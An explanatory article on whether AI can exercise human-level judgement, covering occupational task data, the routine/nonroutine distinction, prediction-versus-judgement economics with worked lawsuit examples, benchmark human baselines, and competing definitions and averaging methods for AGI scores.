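# Human-level judgement in AI, and how to tell when a task is close to being automated

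## Tasks, jobs and benchmarks: the background

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things that otherwise take human thought, such as reading a contract or planning a route. For most of the field's history, each system did one thing, such as playing chess or sorting photographs. The leading systems of the 2020s are general, so a single one can write a letter, describe a photograph and write a program to sort photographs.

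The spread of AI systems has reopened the old economic question of how much paid work machines can take over. It has also raised the newer question of whether AI is approaching the judgement of an experienced person, meaning the ability to decide well when nobody has spelled out the goal or when results come in slowly. Informed people disagree widely about both. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good part of it comes from loosely used words, especially "task", "job" and "automate".

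### General-purpose models and agents

A general-purpose model is an AI model that people use for many kinds of work without rebuilding it for each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, lists summarising text, generating images and writing computer code as typical uses.

For these uses, engineers build a neural network rather than write out instructions. The network is a large web of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and every connection between units has an adjustable strength called a weight. During training, the network produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. By repeating this process over a vast amount of text and images, the network learns patterns that nobody wrote down. A model trained on enough nineteenth-century romantic verse can recognise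 or produce a new poem in that style, although no programmer defined "romantic".

A model by itself answers a request and stops. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and permission to take many steps towards a goal on its own. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) sets four conditions for an agent: it receives a goal and no list of steps, it picks and uses its own tools, it keeps track of its progress between steps, and it delivers finished work without a person stepping in halfway. The paper's example is a request to review a lease for unusual indemnification clauses and draft a marked-up revision. A chatbot could comment on a clause that a lawyer pastes in, while an agent would open the lease, find the clauses, write the changes, check them and return the document. The same model can work either way, depending on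 the tools it is given and how much a person lets it do.

### Occupations as bundles of tasks

A task is a unit of work whose result someone can accept or reject, such as a summary of medical records or a booked meeting. An occupation is a set of tasks that employers usually give to one person. Software takes over work one task at a time, so predicting how AI will affect an occupation first requires a list of its tasks.

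For the United States, that list is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free, federally sponsored public database. It has 1,016 occupational titles and detailed data on 923 of them. According to the US Department of Labor, most of the data come from surveys of people who do the work, and occupation experts provide the data for some jobs. In the current release, the *Task Statements* file lists 18,838 tasks, each belonging to one occupation. A task is "core" if its relevance rating is at least 67% and its average importance rating is at least 3 on a five-point scale; the rest are "supplemental". O*NET also groups tasks into broader categories, from more than 2,000 detailed work activities up to 41 general ones, so researchers can compare record-keeping in a law office with record-keeping in a hospital.

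The catalogue's weaknesses carry over into every study built on it. Each task statement is a single sentence that doesn't describe how hard the work is or what separates a good result from a poor one. A single entry for legal documents, for example, covers both a simple will and an appeal brief. Some descriptions are also bound to lag behind the way people now work, since O*NET's latest release updated 208 occupations, fewer than a quarter of those with data.

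Paralegals are a convenient example. They help lawyers by investigating facts, preparing documents and researching precedent, and the United States had about 376,000 of them in 2024. O*NET's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* page lists 14 tasks. The table below shortens seven of these and gives hypothetical examples of how AI could automate or augment each one. Automation means AI does the task in place of a person, while augmentation means AI helps a person who still does it.

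| Task | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Gather and analyse statutes, decisions and articles | An agent delivers a research memo that the lawyer uses as it stands | The paralegal searches with an AI tool, then reads and selects the cases |
| Request, review and summarise records | An agent requests the records and writes the summary | The paralegal checks a draft summary against the records |
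| Prepare affidavits and letters | Documents reach the lawyer for signature with no paralegal involved | The paralegal corrects a first draft |
| Manage attorneys' calendars | Software books and moves the meetings | Software proposes times, and the paralegal decides who has to give way |
| File pleadings with the court | Software files them and deals with any rejection | Software checks the format and deadline, and the paralegal files |
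| Investigate facts and law to find grounds for a case | An agent settles which claims the facts support | An agent lists possible claims, and the paralegal weighs them |
| Meet clients to discuss their cases | The client talks to a machine | The paralegal holds the meeting with questions that AI prepared |

The same software can either augment or automate a task. When a paralegal checks a model's draft summary line by line, the model is augmenting the paralegal's work, but once the firm stops checking, the task is automated. The difference therefore depends partly on the firm's liability and how much it trusts the tool. Augmentation does not guarantee anyone's employment either. If research takes half the time, a firm may take on more cases, or it may hire fewer paralegals.

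The bundle of tasks is also more mixed than the job title suggests. In the survey behind the paralegal page, 49% of respondents said repeating the same tasks was extremely important to the job, while 47% reported a lot of freedom in setting their own tasks, priorities and goals. The job includes both routine work and deciding what work needs to be done.

A task-by-task count may mislead about that second kind of work. A paralegal decides which clause to research first, when to take a problem to the partner, and what to do when a client changes the story halfway through a memo. O*NET's 14 tasks barely cover these decisions. Economists have often assumed that such coordination would keep people in an occupation even after AI could do most of its separate tasks. Gupta and Kumar reject this assumption, arguing that an agent coordinates its own steps. They imagine agents that close a company's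 monthly books at 80% of a human bookkeeper's quality, with one human reviewer catching the remaining errors across fifty agents. An employer in that position would have a strong reason to abolish the role rather than move its bookkeepers onto the leftover work.

The reasoning holds if the numbers are right, but they are assumptions. Finding a plausible-looking error in someone else's books can take longer than entering the figures did, and the example doesn't show that one reviewer could keep up with fifty agents. Gupta and Kumar themselves give lower scores to tasks that involve negotiation, legal accountability, physical presence or unusual cases when they estimate how much of an occupation an agent could cover. Testing agents on whole pieces of work would show whether they can handle the coordination.

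### The line between routine and nonroutine work

Before models learned from examples on this scale, economists had a workable test for which tasks a machine could do. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) called a task routine if a machine could accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Calculation and record-keeping are routine in this sense, and so is moving a windshield into place on an assembly line. The paper traces the computer back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards. Computers are much faster, but on this account they share the loom's limitation, because someone has to specify beforehand what the machine will do in every contingency.

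A task is "routine" in this sense if someone can write down the rules for doing it, whether or not people find it easy. Most adults can drive through city traffic, but in 2003 nobody could write down the rules for it, so driving counted as nonroutine. Autor and colleagues took the explanation from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People do many things well without being able to say how, and a programmer cannot code rules that nobody can state. Economists now call this obstacle Polanyi's paradox. Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling and managing others also counted as nonroutine, and the theory was that computers would make workers who did these tasks more valuable.

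A short formula carries the argument. Let R be routine labour, C computer capital and N nonroutine labour, all in units of effective work. Output is then

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β, with β between 0 and 1.

The formula adds routine labour (R) and computers (C) together, so a computer stands in for a routine worker. Nonroutine labour (N) enters by multiplication, so each additional hour of it yields more as computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them and C grows. For example, a lawyer with a searchable archive of cases does better research than one without.

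American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the prediction well. Autor and colleagues ranked jobs by their task content against the 1960 distribution. By 1998 the average had risen from the 50th percentile to the 62nd for nonroutine interactive tasks, such as managing and persuading, and had fallen to the 44th for routine cognitive tasks. The shifts were concentrated in industries that computerised quickly, and they were small in the 1960s, before computers had spread. The evidence is observational, as the three economists acknowledged, but the timing is hard to explain by rising education alone, and they found the same shifts within education groups. Almost half of the estimated effect on demand for college-educated workers came from changes within occupations that kept their names, which data on job titles alone would have missed.

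Autor and colleagues treated the boundary as provisional. They wrote that nonroutine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerisation, and a footnote mentioned neural networks as software under development that had so far mattered little. Learning from examples later provided a way round Polanyi's paradox, because a model can learn to write a good legal memo without anyone stating the rules, given enough memos and some signal of which ones are better. The knowledge is stored in the model's weights, and its engineers cannot put it into words, just as drivers cannot spell out how they drive. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that general-purpose models now pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine. Both professions do work that the 2003 scheme classed as nonroutine.

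Exams are an easy case, though, because they come with set questions and an answer key. Training by example replaces the need for written rules with the need for a way to tell good results from bad ones. A test program can often check a piece of code in seconds. Advice to settle a lawsuit is harder to judge, because the outcome may take years and even then nobody learns what would have happened in court. If judging results is the new constraint, the last tasks to be automated may be those with poor feedback, whether or not they are considered routine.

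Another route to automation has always been to change the task. Autor and colleagues pointed out that cash machines took over much of the bank teller's work, although they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation. They also cited the economist Herbert Simon's remark that control over the environment can substitute for flexibility. For example, a robot that would be lost in a street can manage on a factory floor that engineers have laid out for it. A machine can therefore displace people from a task even if it is still much worse than they are at doing the task the way a person would.

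### Benchmarks and human baselines

An economist could apply the old test by reasoning alone, asking whether anyone could write the rules for a task. This does not work for a learned model, because even its developers understand its inner workings poorly, so they have to try the model on the task to find out whether it can do it.

Researchers usually compare models using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. To build one with a human baseline, they first collect the tasks and decide what counts as success, which may involve an answer key, a program that checks the output, or expert graders with a marking scheme. They then recruit people to do the tasks under set conditions and record their performance, which is the human baseline. Finally, they run the model under conditions as similar as they can manage and compare the results.

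A human baseline depends on who took the test and on the time and resources they had. A model may score higher than a passer-by given two minutes but lower than a specialist given an afternoon and a library. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, therefore requires reports to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and any important differences between the human test and the AI test.

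Few benchmarks for models that answer questions about images come close to that. *HumanVQA* (2026) contains an audit of 101 benchmark reports from one broad collection, and 52 of them have no human baseline. Only one of the other 49 gives a time limit for the people who took the test. Other parts of the field may be more careful, but a claim that a model "beats humans" is hard to interpret without knowing which humans took the test and how long they had.

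Benchmarks also become less useful once the best models get nearly everything right, because the remaining differences between their scores are mostly noise and the test can no longer rank them. Researchers call this saturation, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies it systematically. A saturated benchmark is stronger evidence that models have mastered the test than that they have mastered the work it represents. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evaluation gap" to describe how pre-release test results often overstate a system's usefulness because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. For example, a benchmark might test whether a model can summarise a complete set of medical records, but a paralegal also has to notice when a hospital hasn't sent its file, and phone to request it.

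A high benchmark score does not settle whether general-purpose models can exercise judgement across many domains, including those without an answer key, or how to tell in advance that a particular task is about to be automated.

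## What judgement is, and how it differs from skill at a task

People use the word "judgement" for a referee's decision, a grandmaster's feel for a position and a manager's sense of when to leave the staff alone. Much of the argument over whether AI has judgement comes from people meaning different things by the word. Some economists define it narrowly as working out what an outcome is worth. The late philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith gave it a demanding definition that includes caring about the truth. Researchers who test AI models use it for doing well at work that nobody can check quickly. The same task may therefore need judgement under only some of these definitions.

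### Prediction and the worth of outcomes

In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, the University of Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) define judgement as working out what each outcome of a decision would be worth. They distinguish it from prediction, which is using available information to fill in missing information. A weather forecast is a prediction in this sense, and so is the label that software puts on a photograph. They treat machine learning as a technology of prediction, which helps a decision-maker know what state the world is in. People still have to supply the judgement when the objective "cannot be described (i.e., coded)".

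The same economists illustrate the split with credit card fraud in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2018). If a bank knew for certain whether a payment was legitimate or fraudulent, it would approve or refuse it without further thought. If instead its software estimates a 5% chance of fraud, the bank needs to know how much it would lose by paying a thief and how much by turning away a good customer. A more accurate fraud detector would reduce the uncertainty, but it wouldn't supply either amount.

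As a numerical example of the model, suppose a company has a claim against a supplier. It can settle for $200,000 or go to trial, where a win is worth $500,000 and a loss costs $300,000. The odds are even, so a trial is worth ½ × $500,000 − ½ × $300,000 = $100,000 on average, and the company settles.

Now give the company a perfect forecast of the verdict. Half the time it learns that it would win, goes to trial and gets 5. The other half it settles and gets 2, so its average rises to 3.5. For a forecast that is available only some of the time, let S be the safe payoff, R the good risky payoff and e the probability that the company learns the verdict in advance:

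Expected payoff = e × (½R + ½S) + (1 − e) × S = 2 + 1.5e

The bad payoff has dropped out of the formula, because the company never goes to trial without knowing that it will win.

This gain depends entirely on knowing what a win is worth. Suppose the supplier is the only maker of a part the company needs, and the company can't tell whether winning would leave it 5 better off or 3 worse off. If both are equally likely, even a certain win is worth only 1 on average. The company does better to settle for 2 whatever the forecast, so it gains nothing from a perfect prediction.

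The company could try to work out what winning would mean, but in Agrawal and colleagues' model judgement takes time. Suppose each month of delay cuts the value of the eventual result by 10%, and each month of thought has a 20% chance of producing an answer. Once the company knows it would win, thinking first is worth 2.5 on average, which is more than settling at once. If the monthly chance is only 10%, thinking first is worth about 1.8, and the company does better to settle without working out what winning would mean. Some decisions therefore get little judgement because the delay would lose more value than the judgement would add.

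### When better prediction makes judgement less valuable

Agrawal and colleagues showed that easily available predictions don't always make human judgement more valuable, even though a forecast is useless without judgement. Their argument depends on features of a decision that nobody included in the payoffs beforehand.

The company in the earlier example normally values a win at 5. In 20% of its cases, a win would also set a precedent for its other claims, which adds 4 and makes the win worth 9. In another 20%, a win would drive away an important customer, which subtracts 4 and makes the win worth 1. Judgement here means recognising the hidden opportunity or cost when it is present.

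Without a forecast, the company settles by default. Noticing the threatened customer doesn't change that decision, but noticing the precedent does, because a trial is then worth ½ × 9 + ½ × (−3) = 3, more than the settlement's 2. With a perfect forecast, the company already goes to trial whenever it would win, so it gets the benefit of the precedent whether or not anyone foresaw it. Noticing the customer now helps, because a win is worth only 1, less than the settlement.

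| What the company recognises | Average payoff, no forecast | Average payoff, perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Neither hidden feature | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Every hidden opportunity | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Every hidden cost | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Both | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Judgement has value only when it changes a decision. Better prediction leads people to take more risks, so it reduces the value of spotting reasons to be bold and increases the value of spotting reasons to hold back. For someone equally good at both, better prediction raises the value of judgement only if the drop from the safe payoff to the bad one is more than twice the gain from the safe payoff to the good one. In the lawsuit, the drop is 5 and the gain is 3, so better prediction lowers the value of judgement from 0.2 to 0.1. If losing cost 4.5 instead of 3, the drop would be 6.5, and better prediction would raise the value of judgement from 0.05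 to 0.1.

The model assumes that machines can't do the judging, so it is little help in deciding whether they can. That assumption was fair in 2018. A general-purpose AI model can now read a company's correspondence and suggest reasons why winning a lawsuit might hurt it, though the quality of those suggestions needs to be tested. The economists' later work also widens the idea of judgement. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) treats the ability to recognise opportunities to start or improve a process as a separate element. The lawsuit example doesn't involve that ability, because somebody has already noticed that there is a decision to make.

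Even on the 2018 account, people can exercise judgement before the moment of decision. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of driverless cars, where people can say in advance what the car should do in each situation, so engineers encode that judgement and the car only has to predict which situation it is in. They also speculate that the most complex situations may be easier to automate than people expect, because if nobody knows a better action than some cautious default, a machine can apply the default as well as a person can. People would then handle the situations in between, which are too rare for anyone to have worked out the answer beforehand but clear enough that thinking about them helps.

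### Reckoning and judgement

Smith, who also taught at Toronto, thought judgement involves much more than attaching values to outcomes. In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he called what computers do "reckoning", which means manipulating representations, such as words or pixel values, without understanding what they represent. The University of Toronto summarises his idea of judgement as "dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action".

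drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes at length Smith's example of a USB stick. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the stick in the drive, but a trickster swaps the stick for another just before the computer does so, and the file goes to the wrong stick. In Smith's view, the computer has no means of distinguishing the particular stick the user meant from whatever fits the description "the stick in the drive", so the problem is more than a failure to notice the swap. A person knows that the description may no longer fit the stick the user meant, and that when a description doesn't match the world, it is the description that has to change.

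Smith summarised the theory in *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, published in Scientific American. If his coffee cup seemed to jump two inches into the air, he wrote, he would suspect a blink, a jostled desk or an earthquake before he believed his eyes. Someone with judgement takes an impossible result as a sign of a mistake and looks for the mistake. Smith added that a system with judgement must have something at stake and care whether it is right. He also pointed out that we leave children with adults because no list of instructions covers everything that matters, so a child could do everything they were told and still let a disaster happen.

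This goes beyond the economists' definition. In their model, the possible states and actions are already listed, and judgement means working out the payoffs. For Smith, judgement also includes asking whether the list is any good. The company in the example might be weighing a trial against a settlement when the supplier's real aim is to get out of the contract altogether. Choosing the values of 2, 5 and −3 more carefully would not reveal that aim.

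The weakness of Smith's account is that it combines abilities that anyone can test with conditions that are much harder to observe. A tester can plant an impossible figure in a set of accounts and see whether an AI agent investigates it or copies it into the report, but it is far less clear what test would show that the agent cares. drossbucket similarly finds it hard to tell which parts of the theory describe a specific mechanism and which are sketches to be developed later. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) calls the conception "highly idealized" and doubts that it settles when organisations should use AI. That seems right, because Smith was describing people at their best, while an employer may be choosing between a model and a tired clerk at the end of a shift.

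*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reaches Smith's conclusion from the way language models work. It argues that a model's "judgment" is only a probability distribution over the next piece of text, with no evaluation of truth or consequences behind it. The description of the output is accurate, but it doesn't establish what the system can do. An agent that runs its own code, sees it fail and rewrites it has used a fact about the world to correct its first answer. Smith could reply that an error message is one more representation and that the agent still has nothing to lose. That reply is about what the agent is, and doesn't settle how well it will decide.

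### Judgement as work without quick feedback

People who evaluate AI models need a definition of judgement they can build tests around, and they base theirs more on how developers train models than on philosophy. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) repeats the usual explanation that developers have made large gains this way in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Evaluators use "judgement" to mean doing well at this second kind of work.

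METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, an open-ended research task. METR found that the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. These are failures of judgement in the evaluators' sense, since choosing the measure of success was part of the work. Newsroom America reports that the tasks in METR's later capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included designing new AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, and that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

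The evaluators and the economists would classify some tasks differently. Forecasting whether a court will uphold a patent in four years' time is pure prediction to the economists, because the question has a definite answer. The evaluators would say it also requires judgement, because the answer comes too late to learn from. Choosing a restaurant for a friend who won't say what they like requires judgement according to the economists, because nobody has stated the objective, but not according to the evaluators, because the friend's reaction will provide feedback within the hour.

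For measuring AI, it makes sense to say that a task calls for judgement if either its goal is unclear or it lacks clear, fast feedback. This definition leaves out Smith's requirement that the decider care about the result, so a machine could meet it without having judgement in Smith's sense.

### Four hard cases

Real decisions are easier to sort if you ask separately whether the goal is clear, whether feedback arrives soon enough to learn from, whether the decision-maker has access to the relevant context, and whether someone has to answer for the result.

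| Decision | Goal | Feedback | Context | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a chess move | The rules fix it | A clear result within hours | Nearly all on the board | Slight |
| Reading a scan | Clear for the diagnosis, open for the treatment | A biopsy can settle the diagnosis | The patient's history and wishes lie outside the image | A clinician answers for the treatment |
| Sentencing an offender | Several aims that conflict | Years for reoffending, none for fairness | Much of it never reaches the file | Central to the role |
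| Choosing a research project | No agreed measure of importance | Often years | Scattered, and partly unwritten | Mostly for money and careers |

Chess is difficult, but not for any of the reasons in the table. Commentators use the word "judgement" for a grandmaster's ability to predict which positions lead to a win, but everyone already agrees what a win is. A program can play itself millions of times and get an unambiguous result from every game. Playing chess well is a skill, meaning the ability to meet a standard that somebody has already set, and a player can become extraordinarily good at it without any judgement in the sense above. The goal becomes unclear only if the player wants something besides winning. For example, a parent who leaves a piece undefended so that a child can discover the capture has to decide what the child is ready to learn.

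Using a scan takes both prediction and judgement, and Agrawal and colleagues separate the two with an example. Software reports that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Doctors can check this prediction with a biopsy, but deciding whether to do one takes judgement. At those odds a needless biopsy is twice as likely as a useful one, so the procedure is worth doing only if the benefit of finding a cancer is more than about twice the harm of a needless biopsy. The answer may differ between a healthy forty-year-old and a frail ninety-year-old with the same image. The economists leave open whether the radiologist should make this decision, since a doctor who sees the patient later may know them better.

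Sentencing is difficult on all four counts. A judge may want to punish the offence, protect the public and give the offender a chance to reform, and no formula converts one aim into another. Reoffending takes years to appear and bears on only some of these aims. Nobody sees how the same person would have turned out under a different sentence. Software can estimate the risk of reoffending, but a judge who sentenced on that estimate alone would neglect the other aims without anyone having decided to.

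Responsibility differs from the other three difficulties because greater ability doesn't remove it. Even if a machine proposed the same sentence as the wisest judge, a defendant could still reasonably want a person to explain the sentence and answer for it. Smith would treat that answerability as part of judgement. It seems clearer to treat it as a rule about who may decide, which a society can keep or change regardless of what machines can do.

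A rule of that kind can also weaken in practice. Agrawal and colleagues show that people with limited attention will rationally leave some decisions to a machine even where their own input would improve the result, because watching every case makes them worse at each one. A judge with a heavy caseload who always follows the risk score keeps formal authority over decisions that the software in effect makes.

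Choosing a research project is hard mainly because of the goal and the feedback. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports a common argument that "research taste" has extremely long feedback loops, since even peer review often fails to show how much an idea will matter. Predicting whether an experiment will work is an easier part of the decision, because someone may find out in a week. It is much harder to check whether a successful experiment would matter to anyone. If AI gets good at the prediction, the lawsuit example suggests that the valuable researchers will be those who can explain why a project that is sure to succeed isn't worth doing.

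### The moving-goalposts objection

Sceptics suspect that "judgement" is just a name for whatever machines can't do yet. People once took skill at chess as a sign of deep intelligence, then reclassified it as calculation once computers mastered the game. On this view, if a model starts choosing good research projects, people will call that mere pattern-matching too.

Agrawal and colleagues concede that the economists' definition is open to this charge. They write that they have defined judgement "in the negative", as an intervention that nobody can describe, because anything describable could become part of a machine's prediction. They also explain how prediction takes over from judgement. Each time a person overrules a machine because of a hidden cost, the episode becomes data, and after enough episodes the machine can predict when such costs arise. They expect this to stall where events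 are too rare to provide many examples, where privacy prevents access to the data, or where workers refuse to train their own replacements.

A definition based on goals and feedback works better because an assessor can apply it before any model has attempted the task. The assessor can give two informed people the same instructions and see whether they agree on which of two results is better. They can also ask how long the outcome takes to become known, and whether it shows what the alternative would have produced. None of these checks depends on what machines can do. Choosing a research project fails them today. It would still fail them if a model became excellent at it, so the right conclusion would be that the model has judgement about research.

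A task's label can still change for legitimate reasons. If a company finds a way to test in a month what used to take five years, the task has become easier to check, and anyone can see that it has. But the definition doesn't allow relabelling a task just because a machine succeeded at it. Smith's criterion is also stable, but its stability depends on conditions that no score on a task could show a machine has met.

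Slow feedback also makes it harder for people to learn. A judge who never finds out what happened to the people they sentenced has little chance to improve, however long they serve. Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgement is accurate, though they acknowledge that psychologists have found many biases in it. A model may therefore match experienced people at a task with slow feedback because the people were never very good at it, and comparison with a human baseline alone would not reveal this.

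## What "human-level across many domains" means

A human baseline depends on who took the test and under what conditions, so calling a model "human-level" means little without those details. Calling it human-level "across many domains" also requires combining its separate scores, such as those for law, arithmetic and reading a floor plan, into one verdict, and the method used to combine them can change that verdict.

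### Which people, and under what conditions

GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level science questions with four options each. People with PhDs in the relevant science get about 81% right. People who have or are pursuing PhDs in other subjects get about 22%, slightly worse than guessing. A model that scores 50% does much better than these non-specialists but much worse than the specialists.

The human baseline also depends on how results are counted. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract visual puzzles designed to be new to whoever attempts them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that 62% of 13,405 recorded human attempts succeeded, in a median time of 2.2 minutes, but that nearly every puzzle was solved by someone. The baseline is therefore 62% if each attempt is counted separately, and close to 100% if a panel gets credit for every puzzle that any member solves.

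| Baseline | Example in legal work | What a model shows by matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | Someone with no legal training | It can do what most people can |
| Typical practitioner | A paralegal of average skill | It meets the usual standard of the trade |
| Best practitioner | The lawyer other lawyers consult | Hardly anyone could do better |
| Panel | Several lawyers correcting each other | It equals people's pooled effort |

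An employer deciding whether to automate a task mostly needs the second row. Someone asking whether AI could make discoveries that people can't needs the third or fourth.

Whether AI agents or human experts score higher can depend on the time limit. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, the best early agents scored roughly four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Newer agents are much stronger than these early ones.

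Tools are harder to equalise between people and AI systems. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving both the same instructions, response format and external tools. They also recommend testing an AI system as a whole, including any tools its developers built in, but concede that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks evaluators to describe the resources human participants had, which at least lets readers judge whether the comparison was fair.

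Background knowledge is the condition that tests most often omit. A paralegal with ten years at a firm knows which partner hates long memos and which client always leaves something out. The employer wants to know how the model compares with that paralegal, but a fair test would compare it with a new hire given the same written brief.

### Definitions that score breadth

Most attempts to define human-level AI across domains use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI). An influential early one was *Levels of AGI*, published in 2023 by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It rates systems separately on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, a "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, and the "expert" and "virtuoso" levels begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles. A "superhuman" system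 outperforms everyone. The paper classed the ChatGPT of the time as emerging AGI. To count as competent AGI, a system has to reach the median on *most* cognitive tasks, so it could still be very bad at a few.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard as "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human test scores. The definition covers ten domains, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. The table below gives each result as a percentage of the marks available in that domain.

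| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Overall** | **27** | **57** |

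The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could keep learning from its recent experience, as a new employee does in the first week. People have to assess the definition's tasks by hand, so the scores don't update with each release, and the 57% doesn't show how models of late 2026 would score. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that their score doesn't directly predict automation, because it leaves out specialised know-how and physical skill.

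*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says this approach has a stable theoretical core but objects that applying it involves discretionary choices, including how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the domains and how to treat memory. For example, a model may be unable to store anything in its weights after training but able to write notes to a file and read them the next day. An employer might not care which kind of memory the model uses. Hendrycks and colleagues want to isolate the underlying ability and are wary of tasks that a system could solve by a compensating trick, whereas Burnell and colleagues would count built-in tools as part of the system.

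Burnell and colleagues' 2026 framework, which succeeds *Levels of AGI*, also has ten headings, including attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. Evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks to the AI system and to a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then report the percentage of adults the system beats under each heading, with no overall score. The framework is still mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, most of which are relevant to judgement.

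A system above the median under all ten headings has been described as matching at least half of the human sample, which understates how demanding the standard is. Half the sample falls below the median under each heading, so if the ten abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above it in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share would be higher, but most people would still fail to meet the standard. An AI system could therefore be as capable overall as an ordinary competent adult and still fall short, as most such adults do.

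### Jagged abilities and the choice of average

People's abilities are uneven too, but in familiar ways. Someone who can write a good appeal brief can almost certainly read a calendar. Such inferences often fail for AI models because their abilities are uneven across tasks compared with a person's. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, a word that became popular after a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recounts how AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. It also points out that small changes in phrasing or formatting can turn a success into a failure, so users can't tell from a good average score when to trust the model.

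AI's weak spots change quickly. When the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles came out in 2025, leading models scored under 5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9% for that model on the next version, ARC-AGI-3. Progress on physical work has been slower, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

The more a model's scores vary between domains, the more its overall score depends on the method of averaging. Suppose one model scores 95 in law, mathematics and writing but 15 in remembering what it learned last week, while another scores 75 in all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 75, but the first model's geometric mean is about 60.

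| Method | 95, 95, 95, 15 | 75, 75, 75, 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (add, then divide by four) | 75 | 75 |
| Geometric mean (multiply, then take the fourth root) | 60 | 75 |
| Minimum | 15 | 75 |

The arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain fully make up for weakness in another. The minimum allows no compensation, and the geometric mean falls between them. The choice also affects which improvements look worthwhile. Raising the uneven model's memory score from 15 to 25 adds 2.5 points to its arithmetic mean and about 8 to its geometric mean. Raising its law score from 95 to 100 adds 1.25 points to the arithmetic mean and less than 1 to the geometric mean. A developer who wanted a better arithmetic mean could work on whichever domain was easiest to improve.

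*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that Hendrycks and colleagues' score, an arithmetic mean, lets exceptional performance in one domain hide a complete absence of ability in another. GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 57, but its geometric mean and its minimum are both zero because it scored zero for memory storage. However, the geometric mean can exaggerate small improvements. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage, its geometric mean would have jumped from 0 to about 39, even though no user would notice the difference.

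The weights in a generality score can matter as much as the formula. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a score in which four cognitive domains share half the weight and sensory and motor ability gets the other half. A system with full marks in the cognitive domains and none for sensory and motor ability would score 50%, but it would score 80% if all five domains counted equally. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills, so the same system could get full marks from them. No experiment can show which weights are correct, because the choice depends on what someone wants the system for.

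Whether strengths compensate for weaknesses depends on how the work is organised. Suppose a job has four steps, each drawing on one of the domains above, and each score is the independent chance of getting that step right. The uneven model completes the job 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.15 ≈ 13% of the time, and the even model 0.75⁴ ≈ 32%. If a paralegal takes over the memory step and never gets it wrong, the uneven model gets its three remaining steps right 86% of the time, and the even model only 42%. Jaggedness is therefore a much bigger obstacle to automation than to augmentation, where a person can do the step the model is bad at.

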